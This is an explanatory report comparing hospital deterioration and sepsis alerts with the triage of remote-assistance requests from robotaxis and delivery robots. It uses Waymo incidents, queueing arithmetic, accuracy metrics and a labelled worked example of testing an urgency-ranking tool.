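wait for a new request = requests waiting / 140

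| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.9 minutes |
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |

Here the agents answer requests in the order they arrive. Now suppose that 10 of the 200 requests each minute are urgent, perhaps because the car is blocking an ambulance, and that software moves some requests to the front. The waits below are for a request that arrives after ten minutes:

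| | Moved to the front | Not moved | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | – | 4.3 minutes | 600 |
| Perfect ranking | Almost no wait | 4.6 minutes | 600 |
| Ranking with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity | Almost no wait | 5.3 minutes | 600 |

With perfect ranking, all the urgent cars get help almost immediately, and the others wait about 20 seconds longer. That is well worth doing, but 600 cars are still waiting because ranking doesn't help agents answer faster.

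Imperfect ranking also makes some urgent requests wait longer. Each minute, the software in the last row moves 8 urgent requests and 19 ordinary ones to the front, so the 2 urgent requests it misses wait a minute longer than they would have without any ranking.

Waymo would need 100 agents, or to answer each request in 21 seconds, or 60 fewer requests a minute, to stop the queue from growing. Acting sooner also helps. If the company noticed the surge after two minutes and brought requests below 140 a minute, only 120 cars would be waiting. If it took ten minutes to notice and requests then fell to 80 a minute, agents would need another ten minutes to clear the queue.

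The order in which agents answer requests matters more when cars block one another, as Smith saw in images from that Saturday. If three Waymo cars are waiting in line at a junction, answering the second and third achieves nothing until the first moves, and by then both may need to send new requests. Software that scores each car separately could easily rank the blocked cars above the one blocking them. If a quarter of all answers went to cars that couldn't use them, the agents would clear only 105 requests a minute, and the queue would grow by 95 a minute instead of 60.

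A real queue would also level off, because a car that is already waiting doesn't add another request. If all 600 waiting cars were in the affected part of San Francisco, they would be almost three quarters of the 829 that operated there. At 140 answers a minute, agents with no other work could reply to all 829 in about six minutes. But one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, so these assumptions can't fully describe what happened. Agents may have needed much longer than 30 seconds per request, or few of them may have had the right certification. Some cars may also have received an answer but been unable to move.

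### Fewer questions instead of faster answers

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions sent to remote assistance. It can now tell its cars which areas have a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, which should shorten the delay before Waymo acts.

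In the queue example, if half of the 200 requests each minute were about dark signals and cars stopped sending those requests, the agents could easily handle the remaining 100. This remedy is also more precise than switching off every alert, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 surge, because cars can still send requests about everything else.

The drawback is that the confirmation was a safety check, and without it no agent can correct a car that misjudges a dark junction. Waymo hasn't published how often agents told cars to wait when the cars would otherwise have gone. If this almost never happened, the checks added little except delay.

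The change also deals with only one cause of a surge. An earthquake could block roads and cut phone networks as well as traffic lights. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for mandatory backup remote operations. Both want extra permit requirements for large fleets. New causes seem likely as Waymo expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering unexpected situations in a growing number of cities.

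Adding agents during a surge would work whatever the cause. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* quotes Jain telling supervisors that Waymo forecasts demand for remote assistance and can increase the supply to match. In December, any increase was too small or too late to prevent the backlog. Waymo's four support centers can also take over each other's work, but this helps more when one center is lost than when all of them receive too many requests.

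Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, said in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available to riders. This safeguard is more general because Zoox can use it without knowing why requests are rising. Zoox gives no test results, and cars already on the road could still send questions.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer doesn't help if it is wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation.

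An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody crashed, and the board was still investigating the cause when it published the report.

Waymo's cars can reject an agent's advice, for example if their sensors detect a cyclist in a suggested path. This safeguard seems poorly suited to a mistake like the one in Austin. The car had requested help with a fact its software couldn't determine, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. A second agent could have checked the reply, though this would have taken more staff time and made the wait longer. The car could also have stayed where it was until the bus pulled in its stop arms.

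This case shows that an agent can make a car's behavior worse, since the car had already stopped correctly, but one case can't show how often agents make mistakes. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and a long queue might tempt them to hurry. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that this agent was under such pressure.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, and said it had finished updating them by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update. Better driving software alone wouldn't necessarily prevent a repeat of the Austin case, in which the car stopped and a human gave the wrong answer.

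### What seven companies refused to disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All of them refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although its published figures for agents and cars allow a rough estimate.

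The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request help. McNamara argued that the number reveals little about how well the cars drive and that publishing it would help competitors. May Mobility said that companies measure interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. The trucking company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

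The objection about comparisons has some merit. A company whose cars request help early and often might be safer than one whose cars rarely do, yet it would look worse. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed a vehicle's driving plan, which would help separate useful requests from unnecessary ones. The most useful figures for judging whether a team can cope with a surge would be the number of requests at the busiest times and the longest waits for an answer.

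Markey's office devotes more space to transmission delays, which averaged about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. These could be dangerous if a human were steering a car remotely, as Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour when other remedies fail. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, a delay this short hardly matters compared with several minutes in a queue.

The office also cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice, and asks whether the agent held a US driver's license. It criticizes Waymo for using agents in the Philippines who hold only local licenses. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the error doesn't support the argument against overseas staff.

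SFMTA says Waymo's detailed reports to the state regulator cover where its cars stopped during the power cut and for how long, but the company's confidentiality claims keep the reports from the city. San Francisco's emergency planners therefore can't check whether the longest stops were near fire stations or on ambulance routes.

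## What the cases share, and how robots differ from patients

In every case so far, a few people had to divide their attention among many patients or cars. The arrangements differed in what triggered an alert and what staff then had to do, and researchers measured very different things:

| Case | What the software scores | Who gets the alert | Required response | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
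| NEWS and NEWS2 | Six measurements and use of extra oxygen | Nurse, then doctors or a critical care team | Depends on the score | Accuracy; deaths, mostly before and after |
| Epic Deterioration Index, Stanford | Risk of death or intensive care transfer | Nurse and physician | Joint assessment and plan | Emergencies just above and below the threshold |
| First Epic Sepsis Model | Risk of sepsis | Varied; pharmacist and emergency staff at MetroHealth | Varied; chart review and discussion at MetroHealth | Accuracy; time to antibiotics in one randomized study |
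| Second Epic Sepsis Model | Risk of sepsis | Varies by hospital | Varies by hospital | Accuracy |
| TREWS | Signs of sepsis | Clinicians | Confirm or dismiss | Deaths, by how quickly clinicians confirmed |
| SCREEN | Breathing, blood pressure and mental state | Nurse and physician | Acknowledge, assess and document | Deaths, with wards randomized |
| CONCERN | Nurses' checks and notes | Whole care team | None fixed | Deaths, with units randomized |
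| Kaiser Permanente | Risk of death or intensive care transfer | Remote nurse | Chart review, then bedside assessment | Deaths during a staggered rollout |
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | Risk of sepsis | Rapid response nurse | Phone call to the emergency doctor | Accuracy and workload |
| Waymo | No published score; cars send requests | Remote agent | Answer to the car's question | Stops of two minutes or more |

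### Patterns that carry over

Most alerts were false because the events they warned of were rare. At Tufts, Epic's second model wrongly flagged about 12% of the stays without sepsis, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Raising its PPV (the share of flagged stays that had sepsis) from 14.5% to 50% at the same sensitivity would require cutting that 12% to about 2%.

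The formula for PPV is the same for patients and robots, so in both cases PPV falls as the problem becomes rarer if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This may matter more as robots improve. If sepsis had been half as common at Tufts, the PPV would have fallen to about 8%. A fleet whose robots got stuck half as often would see a similar drop unless the software that flags them improved too.

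Results and the thresholds hospitals needed also varied from site to site. This problem is probably milder for robots, because those of the same type carry the same sensors everywhere, which removes some of the differences in record-keeping found between hospitals. But streets, weather and phone coverage still vary between cities, and many fleets mix several types of robot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs operators to the robots with the highest risk or uncertainty. The method assumes that all the robots are identical and ignores network delays, so a robot with a bad connection could have an out-of-date score when it needs help.

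A single disturbance can trigger many alerts at once, and robot operators may have much less time to react than hospitals did. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily sepsis alerts hardly changed in the week after the first case, then reached 1,042 after two weeks and 1,363 after three. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo suspended its service less than an hour after a surge in requests.

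Finally, an alert helps only if it leads to a useful response. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that a score that triggers an action is part of an intervention, and that researchers should test whether the whole intervention improves outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 29%. But an average across many systems can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the responses.

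In *Body and Soul* (2026), one AI model supervised another that controlled a robot. The robot failed 48 tasks both alone and under supervision. The supervisor had intervened in 46 of them, so better detection would have done little for most of these failures. Usually, the corrective grasp, the second attempt or the handover back to the robot went wrong. In an audit of another supervising model, the robot recovered after only 11 of 35 interventions on failed attempts.

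### A safe stop can still block an ambulance

Many robots can stop and wait for help, while a patient's sepsis can get worse as doctors treat someone else. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano. Waymo and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection. These are the companies' accounts of how they designed their vehicles, not test results.

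When a robot can wait safely at the side of a road, a missed alert may only cause a delay. This weakens the hospital argument for accepting many false alerts to catch a few more cases. An operator could reasonably set a higher alert threshold for such robots than a hospital would for patients who might die.

The fallback is less useful if the robot stops in a bad place. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car from a lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder by prompting it to drive forward at 2 miles an hour. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training, but Waymo evidently thinks a car might stop somewhere it shouldn't stay. Other robots have fewer safe ways to stop. A drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a humanoid robot that freezes halfway up a staircase may fall.

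A stopped robot can also endanger people who have nothing to do with it, as when a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Early warning scores measure only danger to the patient, so a score for robots would have to add what each one is blocking. The number of stopped robots also matters, because one car waiting at the side of a street is a minor nuisance, but hundreds stopping in the same district can block the vehicles that would bring help.

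### Waiting for a request, or watching from outside

A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure whether or not the patient thinks he is ill. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars for signs of trouble and respond only to requests. A request can contain information that an outside observer would struggle to get, such as which object the car's software can't identify. But a car may never send a request if its software fails to detect a problem. Hospitals' practice of scoring every patient is therefore worth copying, even for robots that can request help.

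Outside monitoring also produces errors. In *Body and Soul*, the supervising model apparently mistook a working robot for a stalled one and told it to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. The paper also notes that measuring how many stalls the monitor misses would require someone to label every real stall independently. A log of requests or alerts can't replace those labels, because it leaves out stalled robots that nobody noticed.

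*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned method for deciding when an exploring robot should request help with a simple rule. The rule raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. The learned method was trained on 134 simulated missions. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much with a human's help. The researchers report that it led to fewer unnecessary alerts and better exploration, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot.

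Most hospital scores estimate only how much danger a patient is in. To decide whom to help first, it is more useful to estimate how much difference help would make. Suppose one robot has a broken wheel and another needs an operator to answer one question before it can leave a junction. The broken robot may have the higher risk score, but a remote operator can do more for the other one. A hospital might also want to know which patients would benefit most from a doctor's visit, though this is harder to learn from old records because the sickest patients usually received the most treatment.

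### Seconds instead of hours

Sepsis alerts are meant to give staff hours of warning. Waymo's agents usually answer within seconds, and the cars must avoid collisions without them. Remote triage therefore matters mainly for a car that has already stopped or slowed down, and operators should measure lead time in seconds or minutes instead of relying on hospital figures. An eight-hour mute would be too long, because it could hide a new problem with the same robot for most of a shift. A second reviewer, as at Kaiser, makes sense only for robots that can wait safely.

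False alerts about robots may take less time to handle than those about patients, however. If an agent can dismiss one in 20 seconds, checking ten takes just over three minutes. A nurse who spends five minutes on each would need 50 minutes. But the agent can work this fast only if they quickly understand an unfamiliar scene. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* warns that as one person oversees more robots, their workload rises and they know less about what each robot is doing, which can lead to missed interventions.

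### Nobody at the bedside

Hospitals use their scores where people are already watching the patients. The NEWS2 rules let a nurse's worry override the score, and CONCERN is built on such worries. Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses could help separate true sepsis alerts from false ones. A driverless car, by contrast, may be empty, with nobody nearby who knows whether it is stuck or waiting for a reason.

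Kaiser's model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate, but ward staff still visit those patients. If a robot company used a model with the same sensitivity and had no other monitoring, about half of its robots in trouble might have no human looking for them. The same miss rate is therefore more serious for robots than for hospital patients, except where the robots can stop without causing harm.

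Riders, police officers and passers-by can sometimes report a robot's problems, as nurses do for patients, but this only helps if someone answers their calls, as San Francisco's dispatchers found during the power cut. These reports should count for more than the robot's risk score, just as a nurse's worry counts for more than a patient's.

### One fault, one update

Robots in the same fleet often run the same software, so a single fault can affect all of them at about the same time. Patients mostly get worse for separate reasons. Staffing for an average day is therefore riskier for a robot fleet than for a hospital ward, and the COVID-19 surge is a better guide to a fleet's worst hours than ordinary hospital figures.

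Shared software also makes problems easier to fix. Waymo could change how all its cars behave in an area without power, whereas more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) includes a method that records what people do when they take control of any of many robots, and uses those records to update the software that all the robots share.

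That could spread bad corrections too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The fleet method filters out some actions, such as those in the first moments of each takeover, but the remaining actions may still be bad.

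Each update also makes earlier test results less reliable. New driving software may remove one cause of trouble and introduce another, so a ranking tool that worked in March could do badly in April even if the tool itself hasn't changed. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. Robot companies would need to retest more often than hospitals should, because they can change the whole fleet overnight.

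### When a rescue looks like a false alert

As with NEWS, when a patient recovers because staff responded to an alert, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. An alert about a robot is also recorded as a false alarm if an operator frees the robot before it blocks an ambulance.

The effect on accuracy figures can be large. Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients or robots, 20 of them heading for a bad outcome, and software that raises 114 alerts and catches 16 of the 20. If staff prevent 12 of those 16 bad outcomes, the records change as follows:

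| | Nobody responds | Staff prevent 12 bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a bad outcome | 16 | 4 |
| Alerts that look false | 98 | 110 |
| Bad outcomes without an alert | 4 | 4 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent PPV | 14% | 4% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but it looks much worse after the staff use it well.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate this with a real model of deterioration on hospital wards. They took past patients' records and simulated extra treatment for patients the model had flagged. For some of those who had deteriorated, they assumed the treatment worked and edited the record to show no deterioration. As they made treatment more common and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions hadn't changed.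 It fell below 0.5 because most of the remaining bad outcomes were among patients with low scores. They first reported this result in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

If someone knew how many bad outcomes the staff had prevented, the correction would be easy:

true PPV = apparent PPV + (bad outcomes prevented / alerts)

In the example, this is 4/114 + 12/114, or 14%. Nobody can observe the 12, so Ansari and colleagues estimate that number from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it once the software is in use. In a simulation of a million patients, their estimates were close to the true figures. However, the simulated clinicians' private knowledge of a patient did not affect treatment, which removes one of the hardest problems in real data. The method also allows only one prediction per patient and assumes that the software influences staff only through alerts, so it would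 need changes for a control room where operators see a ranked list that updates every few seconds.

Withholding alerts at random would show what happens without them. Ansari and colleagues object that this could put patients at risk once staff rely on the tool. The objection is weaker for robots that can wait safely, so a fleet could probably run such tests more often than a hospital.

Good accuracy after deployment can be misleading too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients who, according to a model, have a good chance of surviving six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so they no longer get treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. Without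 it, these patients die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumors and raises the model's AUROC.

Something similar could happen with robots. Software might predict that cars in one district will stay stuck for a long time, and operators might put them last because helping them seems unlikely to work. The cars would then wait longest, and the records would appear to confirm the prediction.

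Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, if a model's risk estimates match actual outcomes both before and after people start using it, the decisions it changed didn't affect those outcomes. The proof concerns predictions used to choose a treatment, and their results on AUROC assume a very simple setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real wards are more complicated, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that a tool is helping.

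The researchers suggest that successful treatment might help explain results such as the poor 2021 Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model. This is possible but probably not the main explanation. When four health systems later ran that model without showing staff its scores, it still ranked patients poorly at one site. Staff could see the second model's alerts, and treatment prompted by those alerts might have hidden some cases, but the second model did much better on the same patients.

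Intensive care models have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* reports that few of these models account for the treatment they cause, and that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline doesn't require researchers to say how this might affect their results.

For a robot fleet, the definition of a true alert can make the software look more or less accurate than it is. Counting only alerts followed by harm makes successful rescues look like false alarms, while counting every alert that led an operator to intervene makes needless interventions look like successes. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this by using requests that nobody answered. Their training method treats a request as justified if the robot stayed stuck and as unnecessary if it made progress alone. This works best when operators miss requests by chance. If they skip the ones that look harmless, the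 unanswered requests will make the software seem less accurate than it is.

### Replaying what would have happened

Robots have one major advantage over patients, because engineers can rerun a robot's software from the moment before a human intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for Waymo's test cars, which at the time had trained drivers who could take over. For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data and simulated what the car would have done without the takeover. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

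Across 6.1 million miles, simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 real ones, so the collision record alone would have left out more than half of the total. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but few of those were needless attempts to prevent a crash, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety.

Replay makes the problem of hidden outcomes less severe for robots than for hospitals, but Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive". The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, and Waymo's own staff built the models of how people react. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that predicting those reactions correctly is critical to knowing whether a collision would have occurred. A car blocking a street for 20 minutes is much harder to replay. Other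 drivers might turn around, a police officer might move the car, or an ambulance might take another route, and each would change how urgent the original request was.

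## Testing urgency-ranking software for a robot fleet: a worked example

A robot company could adapt the hospital methods to test its urgency-ranking software. This example uses an invented fleet, so its numbers only illustrate the calculations.

### One shift with 500 robots

A company runs 500 delivery robots. During an eight-hour shift, its software gives every robot an urgency score once a minute, for a total of 240,000 scores. Forty times in the shift, a robot gets into trouble it can't resolve without a human. The software catches 30 of these events, and 0.2% of its scores raise a false alert.

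| | Per shift |
|---|---|
| Events that need a human | 40 |
| Events caught | 30 |
| False alerts | about 480 |
| All alerts | 510 |
| Sensitivity | 75% |
| PPV | 6% |
| Operator time at 90 seconds per alert | 765 minutes |

The company could truthfully advertise a specificity of 99.8%, even though 16 of every 17 alerts are false. Operators spend 765 minutes handling alerts, 720 of them on false ones.

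A shift has 480 minutes, so 765 minutes of checking would fully occupy 1.6 operators. Two operators would be busy 80% of the time, but alerts would still queue because they don't arrive evenly. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 2.6 minutes with two operators and 17 seconds with three.

Whether this is a heavy burden depends on how many operators the fleet already has. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one operator in Seoul can supervise more than 20 delivery robots. At 20 robots per operator, this fleet would have 25 operators, who would spend about 6% of their time checking the alerts.

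### Grading each robot once per shift

The company could instead grade the software once per robot per shift, much as hospital studies grade once per stay. A robot then counts as flagged if it had at least one alert, whenever that was. Suppose the 40 events happened to 40 different robots. The results depend on how the 480 false alerts are spread:

| | Every alert graded | Once per robot, false alerts scattered at random | Once per robot, 48 robots with ten false alerts each |
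|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 90% | 78% |
| PPV | 6% | 11% | 41% |
| Flags per true case | 17 | 9 | 2.4 |

The PPV rises because repeated false alerts about one robot count only once, as they do for a hospital patient. Sensitivity rises for a worse reason, which is that a false alert can count as catching a later event. If a robot has a false alert at 9:00 am and gets stuck at 3:00 pm without any warning, this grading counts the 3:00 pm event as caught.

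In the scattered case, calculating specificity per robot instead of per score lowers it from 99.8% to 38%, because most robots have a false alert at some point during the shift. A company that wanted to impress a buyer could quote specificity per score and the other two figures per robot, which look better that way, but the number of alerts per shift would be the same.

### The order of the tests

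Each step below is cheaper or safer than the ones after it, and a tool that fails one shouldn't go on to the next:

1. Define an event before anyone sees the tool's results.
2. Run a silent trial at each site.
3. Compare the tool with the robots' own requests for help and with first-come service.
4. Replay a mass disturbance.
5. Set the threshold by how many alerts operators can handle.
6. Randomly assign shifts or sites to use the tool, and measure harm and delay.

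An event might be any period in which a robot blocks a road, door or ramp, or makes no progress for three minutes without a reason to wait. If the company sets that time limit after seeing the scores, it can pick whichever limit makes the tool look best. People who haven't seen the scores should decide from video which incidents count as events.

Reviewers can't watch all 4,000 robot-hours, and a small random sample would show them little trouble because trouble is so rare. If each event lasts ten minutes, 1,000 randomly chosen minutes of video would include fewer than two minutes of trouble. Reviewers would do better to watch every stop longer than two minutes, plus a sample of the remaining time to look for trouble that doesn't involve a stop.

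One shift is also too short to measure sensitivity precisely. The software caught 30 of 40 events, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Ten such shifts would narrow the range to about 71% to 79% if the events were unrelated. If one muddy path caused half of them, the company would need more shifts.

The silent trial should run at every site, because something as minor as an image format can make a tool fail, as it did with the kidney model. The trial should last long enough to include rain, darkness and at least one update to the robots' software.

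### What the tool adds to the robots' own requests

Robots that can request help already provide a warning system. Suppose they request help in 28 of the 40 events and also send 112 needless requests. The new tool catches 30 events, but the robots also request help in 25 of those. The tool therefore adds only five events that the robots' requests miss, while producing 480 false alerts, or 96 for each added event.

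The tool might still be useful in the other 25 cases if its alerts come sooner than the robots' requests. The company can measure this in the silent trial by recording the time of each alert and request. The company could also use the scores only to sort the requests, which would add no alerts. A fair test would compare how long the most urgent robots wait under this system with how long they wait when requests are answered in the order they arrive.

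These comparisons describe ordinary shifts. To test a bad one, the company can replay the records of a real disturbance, such as a storm or a network failure, using the software and a simulated team of operators. Suppose 100 robots stall within ten minutes. Two operators can check 80 alerts an hour, and the fleet normally produces 64. After ten minutes, about 97 alerts are waiting. The operators have time for only 16 extra checks an hour, so clearing the backlog takes six hours. With a third operator, it takes a little over an hour and a half.

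The replay also shows whether the scores still separate urgent cases from harmless ones when 100 robots have the same fault. If all 100 get a score of 95, the software is no longer ranking them.

### When is a check worth making?

Net benefit weighs the events a tool finds against its needless checks in a single number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of cases. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which a check is worth making. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's p is 10%, so the formula deducts one ninth of a true positive for each false positive.

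The robot company can estimate p by comparing the time a check takes with the value of finding a robot in trouble. Suppose a check takes 1.5 minutes of an operator's time, and finding a robot in trouble is worth 75 minutes of that time. A check is then worth making if the risk is at least 1.5/75, so p is 2%. If the operator's advice works only half the time, finding the robot is worth half as much and p rises to 4%. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a more effective treatment justifies acting at a lower risk.

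Multiplying net benefit by n gives a figure in events per shift, which is easier to read:

| p | Needless checks that one found event is worth | Net benefit per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 25.2 events |
| 2% | 49 | 20.2 events |
| 5% | 19 | 4.7 events |
| 10% | 9 | −23.3 events |

At a p of 2%, the tool is worth as much as one that finds 20 events and never raises a false alert. At 10%, the company would be better off ignoring it. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is positive exactly when PPV is greater than p, so this tool breaks even when p equals its PPV of 5.9%.

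But that calculation compares the tool with having no warnings. If the robots already request help, only the extra alerts matter, and just 5 of those 485 are true, a PPV of 1%. At a p of 2%, the extra alerts have a net benefit of −4.8 events, so the tool isn't worth adding to what the fleet has, even though it looked clearly worthwhile on its own.

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if p isn't based on real harms and benefits. The formula also counts every event equally, so a robot stuck in a car park counts as much as one blocking a fire engine. The company could calculate net benefit separately for each kind of event, with a lower p for the dangerous ones.

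### More alerts than operators can check

Net benefit in this form assumes that somebody checks every alert. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) adapt it to limited resources and call the result realized net benefit. In one case study, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are available, which removes much of the model's theoretical benefit.

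The robot fleet has the same problem if it employs one operator, who can check at most 320 alerts in a shift. Suppose 26 of the 30 true alerts are among the 320 with the highest scores:

| | Events found | False alerts checked | Net benefit at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough operators for every alert | 30 | 480 | 20.2 events |
| One operator, first come, first served | 19 | 301 | 12.9 events |
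| One operator, highest 320 scores | 26 | 294 | 20.0 events |

Ranking adds nothing to this figure when there are enough staff to check every alert, but with one operator, good ranking recovers nearly all the lost benefit. During the morning, though, the operator can't know which alerts will be among the shift's top 320, so the company would have to raise the threshold until the tool sends about that many, or preferably fewer so that the operator isn't busy every minute.

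Singh and colleagues also consider limits that a hospital can stretch, for example by converting surgical beds to intensive care for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives carry a higher penalty. The fleet might similarly call in a supervisor whose time costs twice as much, which would raise p from 2% to about 4%. Only 4 of the 190 remaining alerts are true, and this 2.1% is below the new p, so the supervisor should stay with other work. With Singh and colleagues' method, a company can do all of this on recorded data, before any operator sees an alert.

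The right threshold also depends on what happens after the check. Hu, Chan and colleagues, who studied 21 Kaiser hospitals, note that moving patients to intensive care early might help them but also congest the unit. Robot alerts can similarly overload remote drivers and repair crews if most checks lead to a long session of remote driving or a repair visit. The company should then count those hours as well as the 90 seconds.

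### Why the riskiest robot isn't always first

Suppose one operator has two robots waiting. Robot A causes 60 units of harm for every minute it stays stuck and needs 10 minutes of help. Robot B causes 30 units a minute and needs 1 minute. Robot A looks like the obvious choice, but helping it first does more harm overall:

| | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 60 × 10 = 600 | 30 × 11 = 330 | 930 |
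| B first | 60 × 11 = 660 | 30 × 1 = 30 | 690 |

Helping B first makes A wait one extra minute, while helping A first makes B wait ten. In general, suppose robots 1 and 2 have weights w₁ and w₂ (harm per minute) and handling times t₁ and t₂. Helping robot 1 first adds w₂ × t₁ to the harm from robot 2, and helping robot 2 first adds w₁ × t₂ to the harm from robot 1. Robot 1 should therefore go first when w₁/t₁ is greater than w₂/t₂. Here A has a ratio of 6 and B a ratio of 30, so B should go first.

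This is Smith's rule, which W. E. Smith published in 1956. For one operator and a fixed list of jobs, it minimizes the total harm when each robot's harm grows steadily with time. Real operators work in teams and can only guess how long a job will take. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a summary of a Georgia Tech research project, reports that the rule is still nearly optimal with parallel machines and uncertain handling times, if it uses expected times instead of actual ones.

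Hospitals face the same choice with intensive-care beds. Ouyang, Argon and Ziya point out in *Allocation of ICU Beds in Periods of High Demand* that the patient who would benefit most isn't necessarily the right one to admit if they would occupy the bed for a long time.

In robot triage, a robot's weight should be the chance that it is in trouble multiplied by the harm per minute if it is. A robot with a 90% chance of being stuck in an empty car park may have a lower weight than one with a 10% chance of blocking an ambulance bay. If a robot is blocking other robots, its weight should include the harm from their delay.

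The rule can fail badly when harm doesn't grow steadily. If a fire engine has to pass robot A in exactly ten minutes, helping B first frees A one minute too late. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to some costs that change over time, but a sudden deadline needs a separate rule that moves the robot to the front of the queue. The rule also fails if robots like B keep arriving once a minute, because robot A never gets any help. A company would need a maximum wait, after which an operator helps the robot regardless of its ratio.

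### Randomizing shifts or sites

Once the company has set the threshold and the order of service, it can test whether the tool reduces harm. The simplest trial would show operators the scores for a random half of the robots. But the same operators serve both halves, so the tool would move the scored robots to the front of the queue and push the others back. It would then appear to help even if the fleet as a whole gained nothing.

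Randomizing whole shifts avoids this. On some shifts operators see the ranking, and on others they answer requests in order of arrival. The company should randomize day shifts and night shifts separately, so that neither arm of the trial gets most of the quiet nights. If operators start to copy the ranking from memory on the shifts without it, or if one control room serves several cities, the company should randomize sites or control rooms instead. Managers must not choose which shifts get the tool, since staff on the American heart ward undermined their trial by moving sicker patients into the beds with the display.

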